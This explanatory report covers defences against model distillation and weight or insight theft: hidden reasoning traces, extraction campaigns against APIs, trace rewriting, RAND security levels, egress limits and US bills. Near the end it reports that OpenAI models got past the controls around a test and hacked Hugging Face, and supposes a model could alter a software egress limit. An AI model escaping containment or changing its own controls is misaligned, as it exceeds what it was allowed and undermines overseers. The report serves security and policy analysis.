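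Providers try to withhold information that is more useful to rivals than to customers, mainly the reasoning trace. They also look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Researchers have proposed altering the text of answers so that a model trained on it learns less.

### Hiding the reasoning trace

Closed providers usually show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, without some of the steps that rivals want. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the known methods of extracting reasoning also have harmless uses, so a provider can't treat every request for an explanation as an attack.

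OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much a rival loses when it sees only summaries of a model's reasoning. The results below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A teacher model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces. It then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

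| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Maximum | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Maximum | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Maximum | 30.6% | 38.4% |

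With the maximum allowance of about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests than the student trained on summaries. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability a rival can gain. But the student trained on summaries did better when both had to reason briefly, perhaps because the other had learned to work at greater length. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro, where the score of the student trained on summaries rose from about a ninth of the other's to four-fifths.

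Hiding the trace helps only if outsiders can't obtain it another way. In August 2026, researchers disclosed that outsiders could extract hidden traces through three providers' APIs. Javaheri and colleagues report that Google patched its Gemini models, and OpenAI has since changed how its API handles earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a real attempt, beginning in early July, to extract its models' reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July alone, though OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. OpenAI judged that people connected with Moonshot AI were at the centre of the campaign.

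OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check incoming requests and outgoing text. They also check what the model sends to outside tools, because reasoning can leak there without appearing in the answer.

OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models that adapted their approach to what they saw. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been one attempt to extract reasoning from earlier questions, the expected number of successes would have fallen from about 8,600 to 32.

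These are large improvements, but OpenAI changed the model and the defences together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also published no figure for how often the defences block honest requests, which matters because a filter that refused everything would do even better on this test.

### What honest users lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens but can't read them. The developer O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers need the reasoning trace to check what a software agent is doing. He concedes that a model's stated reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. An agent about to delete the wrong files might reveal the mistake in its reasoning before it acts. A summary may leave out the mistake, and the customer then has to rely on the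 provider to notice it.

OpenAI's changes also create work for programmers. The new models discard their earlier reasoning if a program alters a previous part of the conversation. Many programs do this for ordinary reasons, such as replacing old messages with a summary to save space. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens conversations and keeps the reasoning produced afterwards.

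Hiding the trace does have one privacy benefit. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries can keep a model from revealing memorised passwords and access keys that might otherwise appear in the trace.

### Anthropic's October result

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports "early evidence" that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this in reasoning tokens, saying that distillers were now extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The defences include two-stage classifiers to recognise extraction attempts.

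Anthropic's system for defending against distillation wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. Anthropic described the system as about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

An error rate of 0.1% is negligible for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but it matters more for agents, which may send a request for every action they take. If every request had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that made 150 requests on a programming task would be wrongly blocked at least once in about one task in seven. The true rate is lower, and errors probably cluster around unusual requests, so most customers would see fewer wrongful blocks than this and some would see more. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic charges for blocked requests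 and has asked some developers to redesign their programs.

The reduction of 90 to 99% measures how much reasoning distillers took, not how much their students learned from it. In the s1 experiment, a student trained on 1,000 carefully selected traces, 98% fewer than the full set of 59,000, still made 88% of the full set's gain on AIME. With 1,000 traces picked at random, it made 38% of the gain. A rival that loses 98% of its supply could therefore lose a small part of the benefit or well over half, depending on which traces it still gets. Anthropic's new defences would also make it harder to collect a large set to choose from.

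The result also applies only to Anthropic's own infrastructure, although cloud companies sell access to Claude too. It covers only protected reasoning, so a rival can still train a student model on final answers, finished programs and an agent's visible actions.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Researchers usually test a defence by training a student model on the protected model's output and measuring the student's ability straight away. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable rival would train the student further. Developers of reasoning models commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier studies they knew of left this step out, as did the test in Anthropic's August risk report.

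They first compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. The teacher for most students was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone. They tested the combination only on students with up to 3 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing power for larger ones.

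DeepSeek had found that distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin for a 32-billion-parameter student. Its teacher, R1, was much stronger, which may explain the difference. Neither result is a reason for a rival to use only one method.

The combination works well because each method supplies something the other lacks. Distillation spreads the student's attempts over a wider range of approaches, including some that lead to mistakes. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the approaches that work, but it can reinforce a correct solution only if the student sometimes produces one. The chance of getting at least one correct solution is:

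chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts before distillation and once in 50 afterwards. On an ordinary test, which allows one attempt, its chance of success rises only from 0.1% to 2%, so distillation seems to have failed. But in a batch of 64 attempts, its chance of finding at least one correct solution rises from 6% to 73%, which makes it much more likely that reinforcement learning will have a correct solution to reinforce. Javaheri and colleagues measured this effect and found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the share of problems that a student could solve within many attempts.

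A defence can therefore appear to work when researchers test the student immediately after distillation, but fail once the student has had more training.

### What a student learns from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether summaries protect a model's reasoning. They had a small model write approximate reasoning traces from the summaries and final answers, and trained student models on that text. The rebuilt traces could differ from the hidden ones as long as they helped a student solve harder problems than before.

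The first test used open models, which allowed a comparison with training on full traces. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Right after distillation, the student did worse when trained on rebuilt traces than on full ones. After reinforcement learning, the two versions scored about the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning. But training on rebuilt traces sometimes made the student lose more of its ability on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

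They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. For Claude and GPT, a student trained on rebuilt traces again performed about as well as one trained on full traces. They had no full Gemini traces for comparison, but expected a similar result. They reported the findings to all three companies, which approved publication.

This appears to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which the student trained on full traces kept a clear lead over the one trained on summaries after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not rebuild the traces from the summaries, so it tested a less determined rival. It also used a much stronger teacher, only light reinforcement learning, and programming and security tasks that may depend more on long reasoning.

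OpenAI's test is closer to the models that providers most want to protect. Javaheri and colleagues used small student models and tested only mathematics, where a program can easily check answers for reinforcement learning. They avoided the providers' most capable models partly for safety reasons. They expect similar results for software agents, which also reveal summaries and intermediate answers, but have not tested this.

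Summaries probably keep some useful information from rivals, but existing experiments don't show how much a well-equipped rival would lose. To find out, a provider would need to train one large student model on rebuilt traces and another on full traces, give both extensive reinforcement learning, and compare them on long tasks.

### Finding the accounts

Providers can also try to stop a rival from collecting answers at all. Anthropic looks for repetitive requests and for signs that separate accounts are linked, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing it says it found in DeepSeek's accounts. It also shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a group banned from one service is easier to recognise on another.

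Unlike hiding reasoning, this approach can catch uses of a model that don't require a reasoning trace. For example, a rival might ask the model to grade answers from its own student model, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. OpenAI's revised rules, in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models to grade answers, create tasks or select data for training a competing model, even on someone else's behalf.

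OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞, but resellers can replace them. Javaheri and colleagues think that existing systems for linking requests probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. MiniMax's campaign is a partial exception. Anthropic noticed it before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax still collected millions of answers.

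Stricter checks mainly burden customers who resemble the people a provider wants to keep out. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts, so genuine students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves. OpenAI requires resellers to apply for approval if they give others direct access to its models, but not companies that only build a model into their own app. When a provider closes a reseller's account, the reseller's honest customers lose their service too.

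### Altering answers so that they teach less

A provider could also leave the trace visible but change its text. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, called antidistillation sampling, in 2025. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. The method shifts those choices in ways that should make a student worse at a chosen task if it trains on the text. Stronger settings harm the student more but also make the teacher's answers worse.

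Javaheri and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. They used three settings, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80 problems out of 100 would solve 72, 56 or 11 of them at those settings.

Straight after distillation, students trained on the altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After reinforcement learning, the gap had almost disappeared at the two milder settings, and those students did better than one that had received no distillation. The gap remained at the strongest setting, which Javaheri and colleagues attributed to the student having a very bad teacher. They thought even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

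Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tried to avoid this cost to the teacher. The teacher works normally, and a second model then rewrites its trace. The rewritten version has to remain coherent and reach the correct answer while teaching a student as little as possible. They set two conditions for success:

student's accuracy with normal traces − student's accuracy with rewritten traces > a large margin

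teacher's accuracy before rewriting − teacher's accuracy after rewriting ≤ a small margin

The researchers tried many versions of the rewriting model's instructions, trained sample student models on the rewritten text, and kept refining the instructions that lowered the students' accuracy most. The best version reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they were better at learning the faulty reasoning.

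| | Antidistillation sampling | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider changes | The teacher's choice of tokens as it writes | The finished trace |
| Teacher's accuracy | 10%, 30% or 86% lower in the tests by Javaheri and colleagues | Same or higher |
| Student straight after distillation | Worse at all three settings | Up to 61.3% less accurate |
| Student after reinforcement learning | Gap almost gone at the two milder settings | Unknown |

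Trace rewriting looks much better judged by the results for the teacher. But Ma and colleagues mostly tested students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, the kind of test that made antidistillation sampling look effective. Javaheri and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to defeat any method that leaves enough information to rebuild approximate traces, and a rewritten trace that stays coherent and reaches the right answer may well contain enough. However, a student that has thoroughly learned bad reasoning might produce too few correct attempts for reinforcement learning to help. An experiment is needed to find out which effect is stronger.

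The teacher's accuracy also doesn't fully measure the harm to honest users. Somebody who reads the trace to learn a method or check the model's work would get an explanation that the provider had deliberately made less instructive, even though the final answer was correct. A provider that already shows only a summary has less text to rewrite and less reason to rewrite it.

Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to add a watermark, which could help a provider prove that a rival had trained on its output. The rewritten traces link a chosen trigger to a chosen response. If a student model later gives that response to the trigger, it has probably trained on the marked text. In their tests, a few questions were enough to detect the watermark, with almost no false alarms. But a watermark doesn't prove that a company ran a distillation campaign, because a model could also pick it up from ordinary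 web pages. DeepSeek says its V3 model picked up answers from OpenAI's models this way.

### Cost, delay and evidence

These defences raise the cost of distillation most for rivals with few resources. A small group repeating the s1 experiment with a closed model today would have to use summaries or rebuild the traces, and might then need reinforcement learning to get the full benefit. A large developer already has the computing power and systems for reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that rebuilding traces cost little in comparison, so hiding them may add little to a large developer's costs.

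Slower collection would delay a rival that needs huge volumes of text much more than one that knows which questions to ask. At a tenth of the rate Anthropic reported, Alibaba would have needed two and a half years to collect its 151 million exchanges, and the teacher would have been obsolete by then. But even a hundredth of that total would be 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students.

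Refusing all questions on a subject can give more protection. Anthropic's Fable 5 does not answer cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that this defeated a rival's attempt to distil its cyber skills. But it also prevents people who defend computer systems from using the model for that work. A provider may accept this for a few dangerous subjects, but it can't refuse to help with programming when that is what most of its customers pay for.

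Account records and watermarks can give a provider evidence for a lawsuit, a ban or a request for sanctions, but they don't remove what the student model has learned. None of these defences can completely stop a rival from collecting answers through the API. As long as customers can buy answers detailed enough to be useful, a rival can buy some too, and it keeps the text after the provider closes the rival's accounts.

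## What the evidence implies for security priorities

A developer has a limited security budget, and strict controls slow down its own staff. To decide what to protect first, it has to compare what an outsider would gain from the weight file, from answers collected from the model, and from algorithmic insights, and consider how well it could prevent each loss.

### Three losses compared

The table assumes a closed frontier model whose provider hides most of its reasoning and watches for misuse.

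| | Weight file | Collected answers | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gains | Everything one model can do | Part of the model's skill in the subjects the answers cover | A better way to build models, but no model |
| Delay before it is useful | The time it takes to set up servers | Weeks or months of collecting and training | Until the next training run |
| What the recipient needs | Enough GPUs to run the model | A good base model, and the GPUs and staff to train it | The GPUs, data and staff to build a model |
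| Whether the owner notices | Sometimes, from traffic or access logs | Often, but perhaps only afterwards | Rarely |
| Whether the owner can cut it off | No | Yes, but the rival keeps the text it has | No |
| Whether safeguards survive | No: monitoring ends, and retraining can remove refusals | Partly: refusals limit what the answers contain, but the student may refuse nothing | Only if the recipient builds its own |

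When contractors got into Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview through its API, the company could end their access as soon as it found out, but it could have done nothing about a stolen copy of the weights.

Stolen weights and stolen insights differ most in who can use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a weight file gives a thief a working model without further research, while an insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made each of their own models more useful.

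Their report also gives a figure that helps to put a price on insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. For a rival whose methods are some months out of date, the possible saving is:

computing needed with the newer methods ÷ computing needed with the older ones = 2^(−months behind ÷ 8)

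A rival whose methods are six months behind would need only 59% as much computing power if it caught up. That would save it about $80 million on a $200 million training run. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a thief would get only some of the methods and might not be able to make them all work. The rival would still have to spend the other $120 million, so the stolen methods would be worth a great deal to a large company but almost nothing to a criminal group that couldn't sell them.

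### Why weights might come first

Of the three losses, a stolen weight file is the most complete and the easiest to use. It also contains abilities that the provider keeps out of the model's answers, such as detailed help with cyberattacks.

Weight security also protects some of the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Their measures for insights add to those in RAND's 2024 report on weights, so a developer has to secure its weights adequately before it can reach any of the levels for insights.

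The case for prioritizing weight security is strongest for models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

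If a model is not on sale, rivals can't buy answers from it, so stealing its weights is the main way to get its capabilities. The weights may also stay valuable for longer because no customer has anything comparable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Some output from unreleased models becomes public. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, and hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. A few hundred finished proofs would probably teach a student model much less than the same number of full reasoning traces. But some insiders want to give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the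 model inside the company. If those products return detailed answers in large numbers, rivals could collect them just as they do now.

### Why effort might shift to answers and insights

A released model's most important abilities may already be leaking through its outputs. Outsiders can't tell how much the distillation campaigns improved rivals' models, but the collection of outputs is much better documented than any recent theft of a closed model's weights. A developer that already guards its weights reasonably well may gain more from detecting such campaigns than from tightening its egress limit further.

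Insights are harder to guard than weights because they lack the large size that makes a weight file hard to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, and wrote that insights have no natural "size defense". Attention, the component that made modern language models possible, is a compact idea. Participants in RAND's workshop said an insight of that importance could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

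A RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors for stealing insights, 38 of them taken from the 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are secretly training a model to leak insights, exploiting former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside, and reading somebody's screen over their shoulder. All but the first rely on people or on what someone can see and hear, and none requires moving a large file.

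The experts in the study were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference. They also rated several routes as feasible even for an amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Developers' own AI tools are a newer concern. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

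RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) are based on the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. The table lists the resources RAND assumes each class has and some of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
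| ISL2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments for research; no personal devices or removable media; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks; limits on foreign travel; checks on people leaving secure areas |
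| ISL5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work; living quarters on site; nobody with access to more than one of the most secret compartments |

The central idea is to compartmentalize knowledge, so that each researcher knows only part of how the company builds its models and one bribed or careless person can give away only that part. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so strict compartments also slow the company's research.

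Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that insights are harder to protect than weights but that the problem is "not intractable". The first two security levels are mostly good office security, and many developers may already meet them. The experts largely agreed about those levels but disagreed about the expensive measures at the highest levels. Even supporters of those measures accepted that they would greatly reduce productivity.

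The study is a structured collection of opinions from 20 experts, most of whom worked in security. Only one listed AI research as their expertise. It doesn't estimate how often insights leak or how much each measure would reduce the risk, so a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between insights and weights. It does allow for different priorities, so a company that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights might choose the fourth level for them and only the second for its insights.

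That seems a sensible starting point for a developer with a powerful unreleased model. The basic measures for protecting insights cost little and overlap with those for weights, so there is no reason to postpone them. The developer faces a real choice only when considering restrictions that would change how its researchers work.

### A criminal group and a released model

Suppose ten experienced hackers with $1 million and several months to spend want a model to help them break into companies. They can buy access to the model they want, but it refuses such requests, and its provider watches for people who try to get around the refusals. Stealing the weights would solve both problems. If the model were the size of Kimi K3, they could run it on a single server with eight GPUs.

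A group that wants a model for cyberattacks has easier options than theft, such as disguising its requests or downloading an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The best open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months, so stealing a closed model would give the group a temporary advantage of about half a year over what it could download for free. The group could still do a lot of damage in that time if the newer model finds flaws that defenders have not yet fixed.

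The best defence against this group is ordinary access security, applied everywhere. The developer needs to know where every copy of the weights is, limit who can read them, and require a second form of identification so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. These measures stop a thief from reaching the weights, while an egress limit helps only after the thief has reached them.

An egress limit is still a worthwhile second line of defence, because a group like this usually works remotely and has to send the file over the network. But if the limit is just high enough for the uncompressed text of 100 million users, the group could send out a copy of the assumed model, compressed to 0.48 TB, in about four hours. The security team must therefore be able to respond to an alarm at night or over a weekend. The limit doesn't help if the group bribes an employee to carry out a disk.

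### A rival company and a released model's coding skill

A rival that already has engineers, GPUs and a good base model can train on a frontier model's answers instead of stealing its weights. DeepSeek trained its six distilled R1 models on about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $65,000 at Kimi K3's launch price for output. The rival would pay more in practice, because it would discard some answers and might have to buy access through resellers, but the cost would still be small for a company that trains large models.

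Stealing the weights would give the rival a better result, but it would also be a serious crime that the rival would have to conceal for as long as it used the model. Many companies that would never attempt theft might be willing to break a provider's terms of service.

An egress limit adds almost no protection in this case, because a popular service sends that much text in a few minutes of normal traffic. The developer gains most from recognising linked accounts before the rival has collected much, and from sharing what it finds with other providers. Hiding the reasoning trace also helps, although a rival with good reinforcement learning can partly compensate.

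Even these defences miss text that the rival buys from somebody else. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct collection may be fairly simple to stop but that sales of other people's conversations are much harder to control. The provider sees only a genuine customer asking ordinary questions, and the customer or an intermediary sells the record later.

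A defence that only delays a rival can still be worth paying for. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan puts America's lead in AI at six to 12 months. He fears that rivals can stay only that far behind for "5 to 10% of the spend" by distilling American models, and save their money to overtake later. He offered no evidence for the percentage, and it leaves out the large amounts that Chinese developers spend on their own training. But if he is roughly right about the lead, delaying a rival's collection by two months would preserve a meaningful part of it.

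This rival also has everything it needs to apply insights, and it might learn more about training a coding model from one former employee than from a million answers. Exit procedures and need-to-know sharing, which RAND includes in its second security level, are comparatively inexpensive protections.

### A state and an unreleased model

A state that wants a model that is not for sale has to target the weights or the methods used to produce them. RAND assumes that a leading state can run more than 100 operations a year of the size listed for ISL4 in the table above, and can put far more resources into a few top priorities.

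A state with few advanced chips would gain most from stealing the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A state with plenty of chips might prefer the training methods, which would also help it build later models. Either state would probably try to steal both.

The size of the file protects an unreleased model much better than a public one, because so few people receive the unreleased model's output. The 20 AI safety researchers whose traffic appears earlier each received about 36 megabytes per day. The table assumes that staff use an unreleased model as heavily as those researchers did, that the limit is just high enough for their traffic, and that the thief uses the entire limit. The file is again 3.6 TB, or 0.48 TB when compressed.

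| Who receives the output | Allowed out per day | Time to send the full file | Time to send the compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million customers | 3 TB | 1.2 days | 4 hours |
| 5,000 staff | 180 GB | 20 days | 2.7 days |
| 500 staff | 18 GB | 200 days | 27 days |
| Staff inside an isolated network | 1 GB | 10 years | 16 months |

Keeping a model internal is not enough on its own to protect its weights. If 5,000 people use it for software work on ordinary office computers, a thief could get a compressed copy out in less than three days. A limit on outbound data becomes a strong defence when the developer restricts access to a few hundred people or requires users to work inside the protected network.

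A state could still recruit someone to carry a disk out, so the developer gains most from an isolated facility that bans portable devices and vets and supervises its staff. The egress limit adds a great deal once those controls are in place, but without them it may only lead the state to send a person instead.

This protection takes so long to build that a company that waits until it has trained a model worth stealing will have started too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, vetting programmes and checks on suppliers can take years, and that the strictest measures may need government help. They advise developers that might need such protection to start planning now.

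The model itself may also be a risk. Hansen (2026) recalls in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that in July OpenAI's models got past the controls around a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible. A model that can do this might also change an egress limit set only in software, whether it acts for a spy or on its own. This is another reason to put the limit in hardware that no program can alter.

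### What the American agencies recommend

In the advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that American developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation; and share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

For detection, the agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. These signs are easy to check, but they will also appear in the accounts of some honest customers who run many software agents, so a provider would need further evidence before closing an account.

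Altering answers is the weakest of the three recommendations. In tests on small models, reinforcement learning removed almost all of the effect of such changes unless the changes also badly damaged the teacher model's answers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. A provider that wrongly suspects a customer would also be giving them worse answers without telling them. A programmer could complain or go elsewhere if a request were blocked, but may not notice subtly worse code until it fails.

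Sharing information between providers has the best chance of making a difference. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. A single provider sees only part of the campaign, and a ban may send the campaign to a competitor.

### Bills before Congress

A White House memo, NSTM-4, describes foreign distillation as a threat to national security and existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate against it, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

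The main bill on the subject is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, it would require the State Department to identify and publicly list foreign groups that extract the abilities of closed American models. The government could then impose financial sanctions on these groups or restrict their purchases of American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging its passage.

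Sanctions could deter companies that want to do business abroad, but they wouldn't remove anything a student model had already learned. Critics cited by 何 also object that the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service to define an attack. Those terms are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time, as OpenAI did in November. The critics would limit the offence to systematic extraction through deliberately fraudulent accounts and require the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. The second change seems especially important because most of the public evidence so far comes from the listed companies' competitors.

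Johnson reported in October that a newer, milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack so as to exclude the ordinary sharing of methods and open models.

The most relevant proposal on weight security is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident". A new official in the Commerce Department would receive reports of such incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.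 An earlier draft of wider AI legislation, described by ArcaMax, would require developers to explain how they secure unpublished weights and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules.

AI legislation has generally moved slowly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

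The FRONTIER Act's definition covers stolen weights but not distillation or the theft of insights. That is a reasonable place to start, because weight theft is the loss that an owner can't reverse and might prefer not to disclose. Mandatory reports would also give the government a better idea of how often weights are stolen, although developers could report only the thefts they notice.
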